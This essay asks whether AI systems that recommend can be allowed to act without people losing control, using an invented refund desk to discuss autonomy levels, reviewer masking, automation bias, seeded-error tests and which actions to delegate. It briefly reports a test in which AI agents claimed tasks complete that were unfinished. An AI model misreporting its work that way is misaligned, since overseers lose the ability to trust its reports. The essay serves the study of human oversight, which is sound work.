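# Whether AI systems that recommend can be allowed to act without loss of human control

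## What changes when a system that advises begins to act

Many organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) to advise on decisions. Software reads a customer's complaint and proposes a refund, or reads a sensor log and proposes a repair, and nothing happens until a person accepts the proposal. A *governed recommendation system* is an AI system that proposes actions under set rules and with records kept, while a person decides and carries them out. A *governed operational system* carries out actions itself, within limits that people set, enforce and can revoke. Letting the software act can be as simple as giving it access to the payment system, but making sure that people still have control afterwards is harder. *Human control* means that people can set what the system may do, learn what it is doing, and change or stop it in time, and that an identifiable person answers for it.

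The refund desk is an invented example in which an AI system at an online shop handles 1,000 refund claims a day. It works for ten hours, handling about one claim every 36 seconds, and the average claim is worth $80. Its raw accuracy (how often its output is right before any person corrects it) is 96%, so it gets 40 claims wrong a day. Human reviewers check every recommendation, at a cost of $2 per review, and catch half of the errors, so 20 a day reach customers.

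### From advice to effect

Handling a claim takes six steps: a person or system must observe the facts (the order, the photograph of the broken kettle), analyse them, propose an answer, decide on it, carry it out, and check the result. Older models of action divide the process similarly. *Beyond Static Responses* (2025) applies the military strategist John Boyd's loop of observe, orient, decide and act to AI agents, meaning AI systems that pursue a goal through a series of actions. *Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction* (2025) lists the seven stages in Donald Norman's account of how people use computers. Three of them come after the action: perceiving the new state, interpreting it, and comparing it with the goal.

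In a recommendation system, the software observes, analyses and proposes, while a person decides, carries out the decision and checks the result. Once the system acts, the software takes over deciding and carrying out. It tends to take over checking too, because the program that sent a payment is usually also the program that reports it sent. There is good reason to keep checking separate from acting. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) cites a live test in which agents reported tasks complete while the state of the underlying system showed them unfinished.

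Fatmi (2026) writes in *Faramesh*, which uses refunds as one of its examples, that "inference produces information, whereas execution produces consequences". A reviewer can ignore a bad recommendation, but once a bad refund has left the account, the shop has to ask a customer for $80 back. If the refund desk removes its reviewers without adding another check, all 40 errors a day reach customers instead of 20.

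Even when a system only advises, people may lack full control, and they may keep some control once it acts. The reviewers already miss half of the errors, and part of the cause in real offices is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and overlook evidence against it. Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, argues that people who simply defer to military software that recommends targets have handed over their will, even where every final choice is formally theirs. A fair comparison is therefore between control under the new arrangement and the control people really had before, which may have been poor.

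### What "governed" requires

Keeping logs or having someone watch a dashboard is not enough to make a system governed, though companies like to claim it is, since a log records a mistaken refund only after the money has gone. Mimir Labs' *Earning the Word "Governed"*, an essay that offers buyers a test for such claims, places governance at a single gate that every consequential action must pass through before it takes effect.

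At the refund desk, this means four things. The payment system rejects any refund that has not passed the gate. The gate applies a written rule that a named person has signed, and the same claim under the same rule always gets the same answer. When the gate cannot reach an answer, no money moves. The record of the claim, the rule and the outcome is created with the decision, in a form that nobody can edit undetected. The essay sets twenty conditions in all and allows no exceptions, which seems like a lot for kettle refunds, but one of the conditions is that the amount of procedure should match the stakes.

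Fatmi, who develops a gate of this kind, explains that ordinary access controls are not enough because they determine who may act but not whether a particular refund should go out. In his own benchmark on one computer, the gate took about 2 milliseconds for a typical decision and under 10 milliseconds for 95% of decisions, so a gate need not slow the software down much. But passing the gate does not make an action right, and Fatmi expressly leaves the correctness of the agent's intentions out of scope. If the rule is "under $100 and with a receipt", an $80 refund to a customer who has kept a working kettle would pass the gate and leave a record with no sign of error, even though it should not have been paid.

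### A scale of autonomy

Acting comes in degrees. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe a five-level scale they built for use inside the oil company ExxonMobil. It measures what an organisation allows a system to do, as distinct from what the system is technically able to do. The right-hand column below applies their levels to the refund desk.

| Allowed autonomy | What the system may do | What people do | At the refund desk |
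|---|---|---|---|
| A1, "hands on" | Perform one bounded task when someone calls it | Do the work, using the system as a tool | Finds an order when a clerk asks |
| A2, "instructions on" | Advise | Decide and carry out | Suggests "pay" or "refuse"; the clerk pays |
| A3, "eyes on" | Carry out work of several steps under supervision | Approve actions, or watch and reverse them | Pays once a clerk approves, or pays in a form the desk can reverse |
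| A4, "mind on" | Pursue a goal within fixed constraints, including by irreversible actions | Set goals and constraints, handle exceptions | Settles every claim under a set amount and passes up the rest |
| A5, "mind off" | Act under policies that people authorised beforehand | Set policy | Runs refunds under company policy with no routine review |

The idea of such a scale is old. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) describes how Sheridan and Verplank drew up ten levels for the remote operation of undersea vehicles, and how Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens later refined them into a model of types and levels of automation.

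Systems advise up to A2 and begin to act at A3, where, Zheng and colleagues write, "failures become actions rather than advice". They expect most real applications to stay at A3 or below. Both deployed systems they describe run one level below what the technology could do. The first finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could work towards a goal unsupervised, but the company keeps it at A3 because an unsupervised repair can corrupt data that other systems rely on. The second helps engineers who go through some 20,000 field reports a year. The company keeps it at A2 because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down the well. These cases show that a firm can allow a system to do less than it is capable of. Zheng and colleagues give no figures on errors or losses at either level, so the cases do not establish whether the restrictions reduced harm.

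### In, on and over the loop

Level A3 puts two quite different arrangements under one label. In one, a person approves each action before it happens. In the other, the system acts while a person watches, ready to reverse the action. The usual terms distinguish the two. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) defines a human *in the loop* as one who approves each decision, *on the loop* as one who monitors and steps in on exceptions, and *over the loop* as one who sets objectives and reviews overall performance.

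*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes a person in the loop from a person on the loop by causal role rather than position. With a person in the loop, the process produces nothing until that person contributes, while a person on the loop can redirect a process that otherwise runs by itself. On the older ten-level scale, the change comes between level 5, where the computer acts if the human approves, and level 6, where it acts unless the human vetoes in time. The scale presents this change as one more increment, and Baum and Laux are right to object. If the refund clerk falls asleep while in the loop, claims pile up and customers complain, but if the clerk is on the loop, money keeps leaving the account at the normal rate and everything looks fine.

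One person can hold several of these positions at once. Baum and Laux's example is a car that asks before changing lanes, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency faster than any driver could intervene. A person can influence the braking only beforehand, by setting how sensitive the trigger is. Baum and Laux class setting such limits as a third, "anticipatory" form of being on the loop, though much of the literature classes it as being "over the loop".

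*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also lists a known weakness of each position. People who must approve every decision start rubber-stamping when the volume is high, people who watch for exceptions become less vigilant over time, and people who review totals discover harm to an individual late. A person's place in the diagram is therefore poor evidence of control. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue more generally in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the presence of an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight. They also trace the phrase "human in the loop" to three origins, in aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning. In machine learning, the human may only be labelling training data, which is a reason to ask what any given human in the loop does.

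### What counts as control

The most influential answer comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human input. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets two necessary conditions for such control.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call the first condition *tracking*. The system must respond to the moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts on which those reasons bear, so that it would have behaved differently had the reasons or facts been different. Good results alone do not meet this condition. They describe an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies without a mistake but turned out to be detecting the snow in the background of the wolf pictures. The refund desk's software could have the same problem. It might reach 96% partly by refusing claims that arrive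 late at night, because last year's fraudsters filed at night. The shop's reason for refusing claims is fraud, but the software would be responding to the time of filing, so a nurse who files an honest claim after a late shift would get no refund.

*Tracing* is the other condition. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' business, and commanders who accept responsibility but overrate the weapon. Nobody in this example meets the condition, because no one person has both kinds of understanding. The same problem can arise in an ordinary business, with a refund manager in the commanders' place.

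A system can meet both conditions and still be used to do wrong. A commander who knowingly uses a crude weapon for an unlawful attack has control in this sense, and so would a shop that set its software to refuse valid claims.

Control also differs from oversight, although laws and company policies often conflate them. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) define control as operational measures that aim to prevent failure before or during an action. Oversight takes place at the level of governance or after the event, and mostly detects failures, remedies them or creates incentives to avoid them. For example, a block on refunds above $200 is control, while a monthly audit is oversight. Oversight can prevent failures only by acting through a control. An auditor who finds the midnight rule protects no future customers until someone changes the software. Manheim and Homewood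 acknowledge that the distinction depends on how one defines the system. A factory's quality check can be seen as oversight of the production line or as a control within the factory as a whole. They ask only that managers state which they mean and how the method is supposed to work.

### Whether a person must be there at the moment of action

Participants in this debate disagree about whether a human must be present for humans to keep control, though all accept that presence alone is not enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report the two positions as they stood among weapons scholars. Peter Asaro and others hold that a human operator must take a "near-time decision" to start each individual attack. Roorda replies that commanders keep control if they follow proper targeting procedures beforehand, even if no operator is involved in the attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with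 Roorda that control does not require closeness in space or time, but they doubt that existing procedures are enough, since a commander may follow every step and still not understand the machine.

Wood argues that people can keep control of a machine by limiting in advance what it may do. His example is an anti-tank weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. A commander who knows this can keep it away from farms and building sites, or use it only at night, and can restrict its range, its running time and the signals it treats as a target. For Wood, people keep control if they are in the "policy loop", where someone sets the rules, even if they are absent from the "firing loop", where the machine executes them. He adds that requiring human control over each attack, as the campaign groups Article 36 and Human Rights Watch have demanded, would forbid missile defences that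 armies have used for decades. But he assumes that users act in good faith and know their system well enough to foresee roughly what it will do, and he excludes systems that go on learning once they are in use.

For AI agents, Baum and colleagues give a more practical reason to exercise control earlier. Their example is a software secretary that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. If she approves every reply, she hasn't delegated anything, but if she only looks at totals, she learns of problems too late. Over a week the agent turns down a number of meetings, each for a sound reason, but most of the people it turns down happen to be students she has a duty to supervise, a pattern that no single refusal reveals. They propose that she write down beforehand her purposes, the limits of the agent's authority, the considerations it should weigh and the conditions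 under which it must check with her, then revise all this after inspecting what it did. She would still intervene in real time in cases that meet those conditions.

Baum and colleagues concede that written agendas and inspection schedules can produce an illusion of control, and that their framework makes the illusion easier to spot but doesn't prevent it. They also think current agents probably fail the technical requirements. If so, Baum and colleagues would defer high-risk deployments until agents can meet them.

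On balance, the case against requiring a human to be present looks sound, but it applies to fewer kinds of system than its examples suggest. A grenade or an anti-tank missile can do only a few things. Manheim and Homewood point out that designing controls requires a known system and enough feedback, and is impossible if nobody limits what the system can do. A refund system that can only pay or refuse, up to a ceiling, is similarly limited, unlike an agent with access to the shop's email, stock and bank account. The dispute has also relied so far on examples, without measurements of whether limits set in advance hold in practice.

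### Four questions to ask of any system

These ideas reduce to four questions, which apply equally to a system that advises and to one that acts.

1. *Authority:* what may the system do without asking, who granted that, and who can take it back?
2. *Risk:* how often is it wrong, how much harm does an error do, and can anyone undo it?
3. *Intervention:* can a person stop or change what it is doing before the harm is complete?
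4. *Consequences:* does anyone connect its actions to their later effects, including effects that appear only when many actions add up?

*Who Can Say No?* (2026) usefully compares the authority given to AI agents with a power of attorney, which is written, names a person, sets limits and can be revoked. Its claim that agents today receive control with none of these four features is too sweeping, since ExxonMobil at least has written levels. For the refund desk, the solution would be an authority envelope, which states the actions, amounts and conditions within which the software may pay without approval.

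*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) notes that human oversight cannot address every risk, so the question of risk has to come before the question of supervision. Zheng and colleagues contrast an agent that commits changes to a code repository, where engineers can restore the earlier version, with one that sends commands to a chemical plant. Refunds fall between the two because the shop can sometimes recover the money.

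According to the University of York's *Human control of AI and autonomy* (2019), a person needs time, knowledge and skill to intervene, and the knowledge has to come from somewhere other than the system. Where these are missing, people have to exercise control through the earlier decision to deploy the system, or through an automatic cut-off like the one that suspends trading in a share when its price leaves a set range. The refund desk handles $8,000 of claims an hour. If a fault makes the software pay every claim, a manager who reads the figures at closing time won't find out until as much as $80,000 has been paid out.

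*Who Can Say No?* asks organisations to record who acted on a system's output, who could have overruled it, and what the outcome was. The outcome is the easiest of these to neglect. It is also hard to learn at the refund desk, because customers will probably write in when the software refuses a valid claim but probably not when it sends them $80 by mistake.

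## Measuring how good the advice is without its reviewers

Customers of the refund desk get the right answer 98% of the time. This is the desk's *delivered accuracy*, meaning how often the final result is right after reviewers correct the software's mistakes. A manager who wants to let the software pay refunds alone needs its raw accuracy, before any correction. This example assumes it is 96%, but a real shop would have to measure it, and an estimate from its ordinary records would be too high.

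### How review hides errors

Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calls this problem *masking*. The corrections that keep quality high also hide how good the system is by itself. He writes the relation as

delivered accuracy = raw accuracy + (1 − raw accuracy) × catch rate

where the *catch rate* is the share of the system's errors that a reviewer detects and blocks. Dividing delivered accuracy by raw accuracy gives his *masking index*. In his worked example the raw accuracy is 0.667 and the catch rate is 0.70. Reviewers repair 0.70 of the missing 0.333, which adds 0.233, so delivered accuracy is 0.90 and the index is 1.35. Anyone who judged this system by its results would think it 35% more accurate than it is.

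At the refund desk, accuracy after review is 0.96 + 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.98. Removing the reviewers would double the errors that reach customers, yet the index is only 1.02. The index is a poor guide for good systems because two accuracies close to 100% always have a ratio close to 1. Counting errors works better. Removing review multiplies them by 1 ÷ (1 − catch rate), which is 2 at the refund desk, 3.3 in Azevedo's example, and 10 for reviewers who catch 90%. The better a shop's reviewers are, the more misleading its record is about how good the advice would be without them.

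Azevedo also derives the smallest share of outputs that people must review to reach a quality target:

share to review = (target − raw accuracy) ÷ ((1 − raw accuracy) × catch rate)

Azevedo illustrates it with a weaker system, which is 55% accurate before review, and reviewers who catch 65% of its errors. To deliver 80% accuracy, they must review at least 85% of its output. At the refund desk, reviewing half of the claims would deliver 97%, and reviewing all of them would deliver 98%. Reaching 99% would require reviewing 150% of the claims, which is impossible. In such a case, he would not delegate the task in its current form.

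The formula assumes that reviewed outputs are no more likely to be wrong than the rest. In practice, a system may give some sign of which outputs are doubtful, and reviewers can start with those. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. Unaided accuracy alone therefore doesn't determine how much review a system needs.

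Azevedo supports his argument with theory and simulation. In his simulations, a policy that set the system's authority by its delivered accuracy gave it 36% too much. But the simulator is built on the same assumptions as the equations, including that the catch rate never changes and that the system does not adapt to its reviewers. He presents these runs as internal checks of the model, and they used no data from a working organisation. The central formula is bookkeeping and hardly needs an experiment, but the assumption of a fixed catch rate does need to be tested.

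The simple formula also ignores the errors reviewers create by overturning correct recommendations. The refund desk's reviewers see 960 correct recommendations a day. If they wrongly overturned 2% of these, they would create about 19 errors while repairing 20, and the shop would be paying $2,000 a day to have about one fewer error. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians that suggests this concern is real. Physicians who could use a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, against 74% for those without it. The model working alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians who had the model either rejected much of what it got right or never got it to produce those answers. Removing reviewers might therefore do less damage than the formula predicts,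 or even help, and a manager can only find out by measuring.

### Why agreement is a bad measure

The easiest number to get is how often reviewers accept the software's recommendation. If reviewers at the refund desk overturn no correct recommendations, they accept 980 of 1,000, which are the 960 correct ones and the 20 wrong ones they miss. A manager who takes this 98% for the software's own accuracy will expect 20 errors a day once the reviewers are gone, instead of the true 40.

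The agreement rate also rises when reviewers miss more errors. Suppose the reviewers get tired and catch only a quarter of the errors. They accept 990 recommendations, so agreement rises to 99% while delivered accuracy falls to 97%. To a manager watching the dashboard, the software would seem to be improving. In the extreme case, Ghanem (2026) writes in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing it.

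Careful reviewers can also agree with wrong advice. Ghanem explains this with a result from the study of software reliability. Multiplying the system's average error rate by the reviewers' average miss rate gives the share of cases in which an error gets through. This is accurate only if the system's errors are no more common on the cases where reviewers are weak. Otherwise a covariance term must be added, which measures how much the two kinds of failure coincide. It is positive when the same cases are hard for both, as a skilfully faked photograph of a cracked kettle might be. Ghanem argues that showing reviewers the machine's verdict first makes this overlap worse, because they then adopt its assumptions. His paper is conceptual and he lists that claim as an untested hypothesis, though experiments on automation bias give it indirect support.

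### What experiments on automation bias have found

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports one of the more careful experiments, run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians each diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. The researchers randomly assigned half the physicians to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three assessors scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in.

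Physicians with sound advice averaged 84.9%, and those with partly flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These averages cover all six cases, so the loss on the three with bad advice was probably larger. But no group worked without advice, so part of the gap may reflect the benefit of good advice that the second group missed on those three cases. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a separate simulated study of 223 health professionals that included an unaided baseline. Wrong advice reduced accuracy significantly below that baseline.

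*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an earlier study by Dratsch and colleagues, which tested whether experience protects radiologists from wrong AI suggestions. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%, so experience helped, but they still rated more than half of the mammograms incorrectly when the suggestion was wrong.

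Other studies have found little or no automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks from their own work, while many of the positive results came from online workers with no stake in the answer. The survey suggests that participants often had no reason to check properly. This is a fair criticism of much of the literature, but it doesn't apply to the studies of physicians and radiologists, who were experts doing fairly realistic tasks.

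Small details of the reviewer's job also matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's labels and were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra effort. A refund screen on which "accept" takes one click and "reject" requires a written reason would probably also make reviewers less likely to reject a wrong recommendation.

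Reviewers can also improve with help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases, again with deliberate errors in three of the recommendations. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. But the rating partly revealed where the errors were, so the benefit depends on how well the other models detect errors.

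These results vary too much for a shop to assume that any of their catch rates applies to its own reviewers. The experiments also used far more bad advice than the 4% that refund reviewers see, and people may not search as hard for errors that rare. The shop has to measure how often its reviewers catch bad advice on the screens they actually use.

### Judging before seeing the advice

The most direct way to measure raw accuracy is to have a person decide a random sample of claims before seeing what the software proposed. The software's answers go into a separate file, and someone compares the two sets later. Where they differ, a senior colleague decides the claim without knowing which answer is the software's. That colleague should also check some of the claims on which the two agree, since both can be wrong.

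This procedure takes longer than ordinary review because it gives up the time that the advice was meant to save. It also needs a standard of correctness, which can be hard to find. *High Time for Pathology AI* notes that expert pathologists often disagree about the same sample, and it suggests using a consensus of several experts, further laboratory tests or the patient's eventual outcome. For a kettle, the equivalent would be to have it returned and test it.

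The sample also shows how people do without the software, but someone who has worked with advice for a year may judge differently from someone who never had it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice and found that only 51 dealt with such changes. They propose giving some people advice throughout, giving others none, and starting or stopping it for the rest at staggered dates. Comparing these groups separates the effect of seeing advice for the first time from the effect of growing used to it, and both from any change in people's unaided skill. A shop with five reviewers is too small for this design, but it can retest the same reviewers every few months.

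### Running the system silently

A shop that has not yet started using the software can run it silently, which hospitals also call *shadow mode*. The software processes every real claim as it arrives, staff decide without seeing its output, and the shop later compares their decisions with that output. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a British evaluation that tested software this way. Radiologists and clinicians could not see the software's output, so its mistakes could not affect patients and automation bias could not affect the results. The evaluators then used what they learned to set up the system and prepare its safety documents.

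A silent trial is a better test than an offline test on old cases. *TRIAGE*, a review of how to evaluate medical AI, explains that offline tests can substantially overestimate reliability in real conditions, where information is incomplete and equipment varies. A researcher quoted in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* also warns that a tool that works in one hospital may not work in another. However, there is no formal guidance on how to run a silent trial, and *Clinical AI Beyond Development* reports that methods differ widely, so passing one can mean very little.

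During a silent run, the shop pays for both the staff and the software but gets no benefit from the software until the run ends. A silent run also cannot show what happens when people start to respond to the system. For example, *High Time for Pathology AI* points out that it cannot show a reduction in workload. For the refund desk, the bigger gap is fraud, because nobody tries to fool software that cannot issue refunds. A silent run also leaves the payment step untested, and a correctly approved refund can still go to the wrong account.

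### Planting known errors

Seeded errors are wrong recommendations planted among the real ones to measure the reviewers' catch rate. Whoever plants them counts how many the reviewers stop and makes sure that none leads to a payment. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) gives two precedents from American regulation. Airport screeners see fictitious weapons projected onto their live X-ray images, and clinical laboratories must process samples whose correct results only the regulator knows. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* also warns that such tests probably overstate detection in real life, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test.

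The test must include good recommendations as well as bad ones. Otherwise, as Gan and Gan (2026) point out in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, a reviewer who rejects everything would appear perfect. They recommend d′ ("d-prime"), a standard measure from psychology that combines the share of bad recommendations a reviewer catches with the share of good ones the reviewer wrongly stops. A reviewer who catches 50% of bad recommendations and wrongly stops 5% of good ones has a d′ of about 1.6, and so does one who catches 79% and wrongly stops 20%. The second reviewer is stricter but no better at telling good recommendations from bad. Gan and Gan calculate that a test of 100 bad and 100 good recommendations would measure the first reviewer's d′ with a standard error of about 0.25, which is precise enough to tell a good reviewer from a poor one but not to detect a small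 decline.

The refund desk can also use its catch rate to estimate the software's accuracy without review. Suppose reviewers catch 50 of 100 planted errors, and on a normal day they correct 20 real recommendations. The software is then making about 20 ÷ 0.5 = 40 errors a day. With only 100 planted errors, the true catch rate could easily be from 40% to 60%, so the software could be making between about 33 and 50 errors a day.

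This inference works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. If reviewers caught 80 of the 100 planted errors but still only half of the real ones, the desk would calculate 25 errors a day when there were 40. Ghanem's *coincident-failure ratio* checks for this by dividing the reviewers' miss rate on the system's errors by their miss rate on independently planted errors. Here the ratio is 50% ÷ 20% = 2.5. A ratio of 1 would mean that reviewers miss both kinds of error equally often. To calculate the ratio, the desk needs a sample of the system's real errors, which only blind judgement or later outcomes can supply.

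### Checking against what happened later

Outcomes are less trustworthy evidence than they seem, because the decision itself determines which ones anyone sees. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) calls this the *selective labels problem*. At the refund desk, complaints reveal wrong refusals but hardly any wrong payments. To find more of these payments, the shop could ask a random sample of paid customers to send the product back, though this would add postage costs and cause some irritation.

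The same work also offers a way to judge how a system would perform alone without letting it decide any real cases. The organisation records the AI's recommendation for every case but shows it to the people deciding only in cases chosen at random. The method then uses the decisions and outcomes to calculate upper and lower limits on how much better or worse the AI would have done by itself than people deciding with or without its help. These limits may be wide because some outcomes remain unseen.

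### How many cases are enough

Suppose the desk checks a random sample of *n* recommendations against a reliable standard and finds no errors. If the software's true error rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the largest *p* for which this chance is at least 5%. It is close to 3 ÷ *n*, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

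| Cases checked, with no errors | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Errors a day that the bound allows at the refund desk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 30 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 12 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |

A run of 250 cases without an error would practically rule out an error rate of 4%, at which one would expect ten errors. But software that gets 1% of claims wrong has about an 8% chance of producing such a run. If the desk restarts the count after every error, it will eventually get a clean run whatever the true error rate is, so it has to fix the sample size beforehand and report every attempt.

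The table also assumes that the people checking find every error. If the 250 cases come from ordinary supervised work and reviewers catch only half the errors, the 1.2% bound applies to the errors they notice, and the bound on all errors is about 2.4%. Showing that the true rate is below 0.1% would take about 6,000 such cases rather than 3,000. Masking affects a pilot programme in this way when the programme counts its supervised successes as proof.

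When a sample does contain errors, the estimate is rougher than people tend to expect. Ten errors in 250 claims suggest a rate of 4%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 7%. Narrowing the range to within one point of 4% takes roughly 1,500 claims. At the desk's $2 per review, this costs $3,000, or somewhat more if deciding without advice takes longer. That is a day and a half of the normal review budget, so a refund desk has no good reason not to do it. A hospital department that sees 20 relevant patients a month would need more than six years to collect that many cases.

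### What breaks the calculation

The calculation requires the cases to be independent, so that the result on one claim does not help predict the result on the next. Suppose the 250 claims concern 25 faulty products, with ten claims about each, and the software always treats claims about the same product alike. The sample then contains only 25 independent cases, and the upper bound rises from 1.2% to about 11%.

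Error rates also count every error equally, however much damage it does. If the software misplaces a decimal point once in 10,000 claims and pays $8,000 instead of $80, the shop loses about as much on average as it would by getting 1% of ordinary claims wrong. Yet there is a 74% chance that a test of 3,000 claims would miss this error entirely. A larger sample is usually the wrong remedy for rare, severe errors. A limit on the size of each payment would stop this one without anyone having to estimate how often it happens.

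A sample also describes only the claims and software it included. A new product line, a new version of the model or a new kind of fraud can suddenly change raw accuracy, and the reviewers may be slow to notice. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 participants revised their beliefs about an AI system's accuracy at roughly half the rate the evidence justified, and their reliance on the system followed those beliefs. If an update made the refund software worse, reviewers who had learned to trust the old version would probably keep accepting its recommendations for some time. The desk should therefore start a new count after every change to the model and keep a small blind sample running permanently.

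Some harms take time to appear. A customer whose valid claim the software refused may wait weeks before disputing the charge with the bank, or may never shop there again. If customers have 60 days to dispute a payment, the desk must wait 60 days after handling a claim before it can use outcomes to count the decision as correct. The desk handles three thousand claims in three days, so a test of that many claims takes about nine weeks when judged by outcomes.

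## Choosing which actions may be handed over

Even a reliable figure for raw accuracy is not enough to decide whether the refund software may act, because handling one claim can involve several actions. The software might request a receipt, pay, refuse, or close the customer's account for suspected fraud. An unnecessary request for a receipt takes up a few minutes of a customer's time, while a customer whose account is wrongly closed could lose their store credit.

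A manager therefore has to judge each class of action separately, where a class is a group of actions similar enough in effect for one rule to cover. Ghanem makes this point about software that tests other software for security flaws. He thinks it is a mistake to ask whether the testing software should be autonomous, because the answer differs between attacking an isolated copy of a system and attacking the live system.

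Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, sort the actions of AI agents in finance into twelve classes, mainly by how easily someone can undo them. The classes run from reading records, through drafting, contacting customers and moving funds, to creating further agents. They point out that, judged by the action alone, an agent that reads records with no supervision is less risky than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. Knowing that a person approves every action is therefore of little use without knowing what those actions are.

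### Grading a class of action

Five properties mostly determine the grade of a class of actions: how severe the harm from an error is, whether anyone can reverse it, how long it takes to show, how many people it affects, and how much time there is for review. The table applies them to the refund desk.

| Action | Severity | Reversibility | Time until harm shows | People affected | Time for review |
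|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request a document | A few minutes of the customer's time | Nobody can unsend the message, but the shop can withdraw the request | Days | One customer | Hours |
| Pay | $80 on average | Sometimes, if the customer cooperates | Often never | The shop | About a day |
| Refuse | $80, and perhaps a lost customer | Easy, if the customer complains | Weeks, or never | One customer, or many if the refusals follow a pattern | About a day |
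| Close an account | Loss of store credit and order history | Partial | The customer's next login | One household | Several days |

Ghanem considers reversibility the most important criterion, because it "converts an error into a cost". The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* also uses it, along with the duration of the effects, to help place automated government decisions on one of four impact levels. But reversibility does little good unless someone notices the error in time. If the shop can recall a payment only within a week, it can't reverse a mistake it discovers after a month.

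On these grades, the software could request documents on its own and pay claims within limits, while a person would decide whether to close an account. Refusals are harder to grade because the shop can reverse any of them in a minute, but will only do so for customers who complain. It could let the software refuse claims that a fixed rule settles, such as a claim for an order that does not exist, and have a person decide all other refusals.

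The time available for review depends on the reviewers as well as the action. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) states that the number of cases multiplied by the time a proper review takes must not exceed the time reviewers have. Five reviewers who work the desk's full ten hours have 3,000 minutes, or three minutes for each of 1,000 claims. If claims double after a holiday sale, they have 90 seconds for each. The paper cites evidence that after promotions cut the time patent examiners had for each application, they searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid.

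Some actions leave no time for human review. Banks let software block a suspicious card payment within milliseconds because no person could review it while the customer waits at the till. Ghanem writes that when a decision must be made faster than a competent person can review it, the only choices are to let the system act within limits or not to automate the action.

Ghanem also asks whether an independent check exists and whether an adversary can shape what the system sees. If there is no good check and an adversary can shape the inputs, the software may only advise. At the refund desk, a customer's claim that a parcel never arrived can be checked against the carrier's tracking record, which neither the customer nor the software wrote. If the customer sends a photograph of a cracked kettle, the only evidence comes from the person who wants the money. Strictly applied, Ghanem's rule would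 let the software pay for lost parcels but not for photographed kettles.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by the Singapore government agency IMDA, describes how Dayos, which sells automation software, decided which internal IT requests its agent could handle. The company scored every type of request for severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent now handles 60% of requests alone, including password resets, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. Another 30% need an engineer's approval, and the agent does not touch the remaining 10%, such as security changes. The case study reports savings of $121,000 a year in licence fees but no error rates, so it shows that a company can sort its actions this way, but not that Dayos sorted them correctly. Password resets are a questionable choice for the agent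 to handle alone, because if it resets a password for an impostor, the company can lock the intruder out again but cannot take back what they copied. Dayos's three criteria might miss this problem, which Ghanem's question about adversaries would have revealed.

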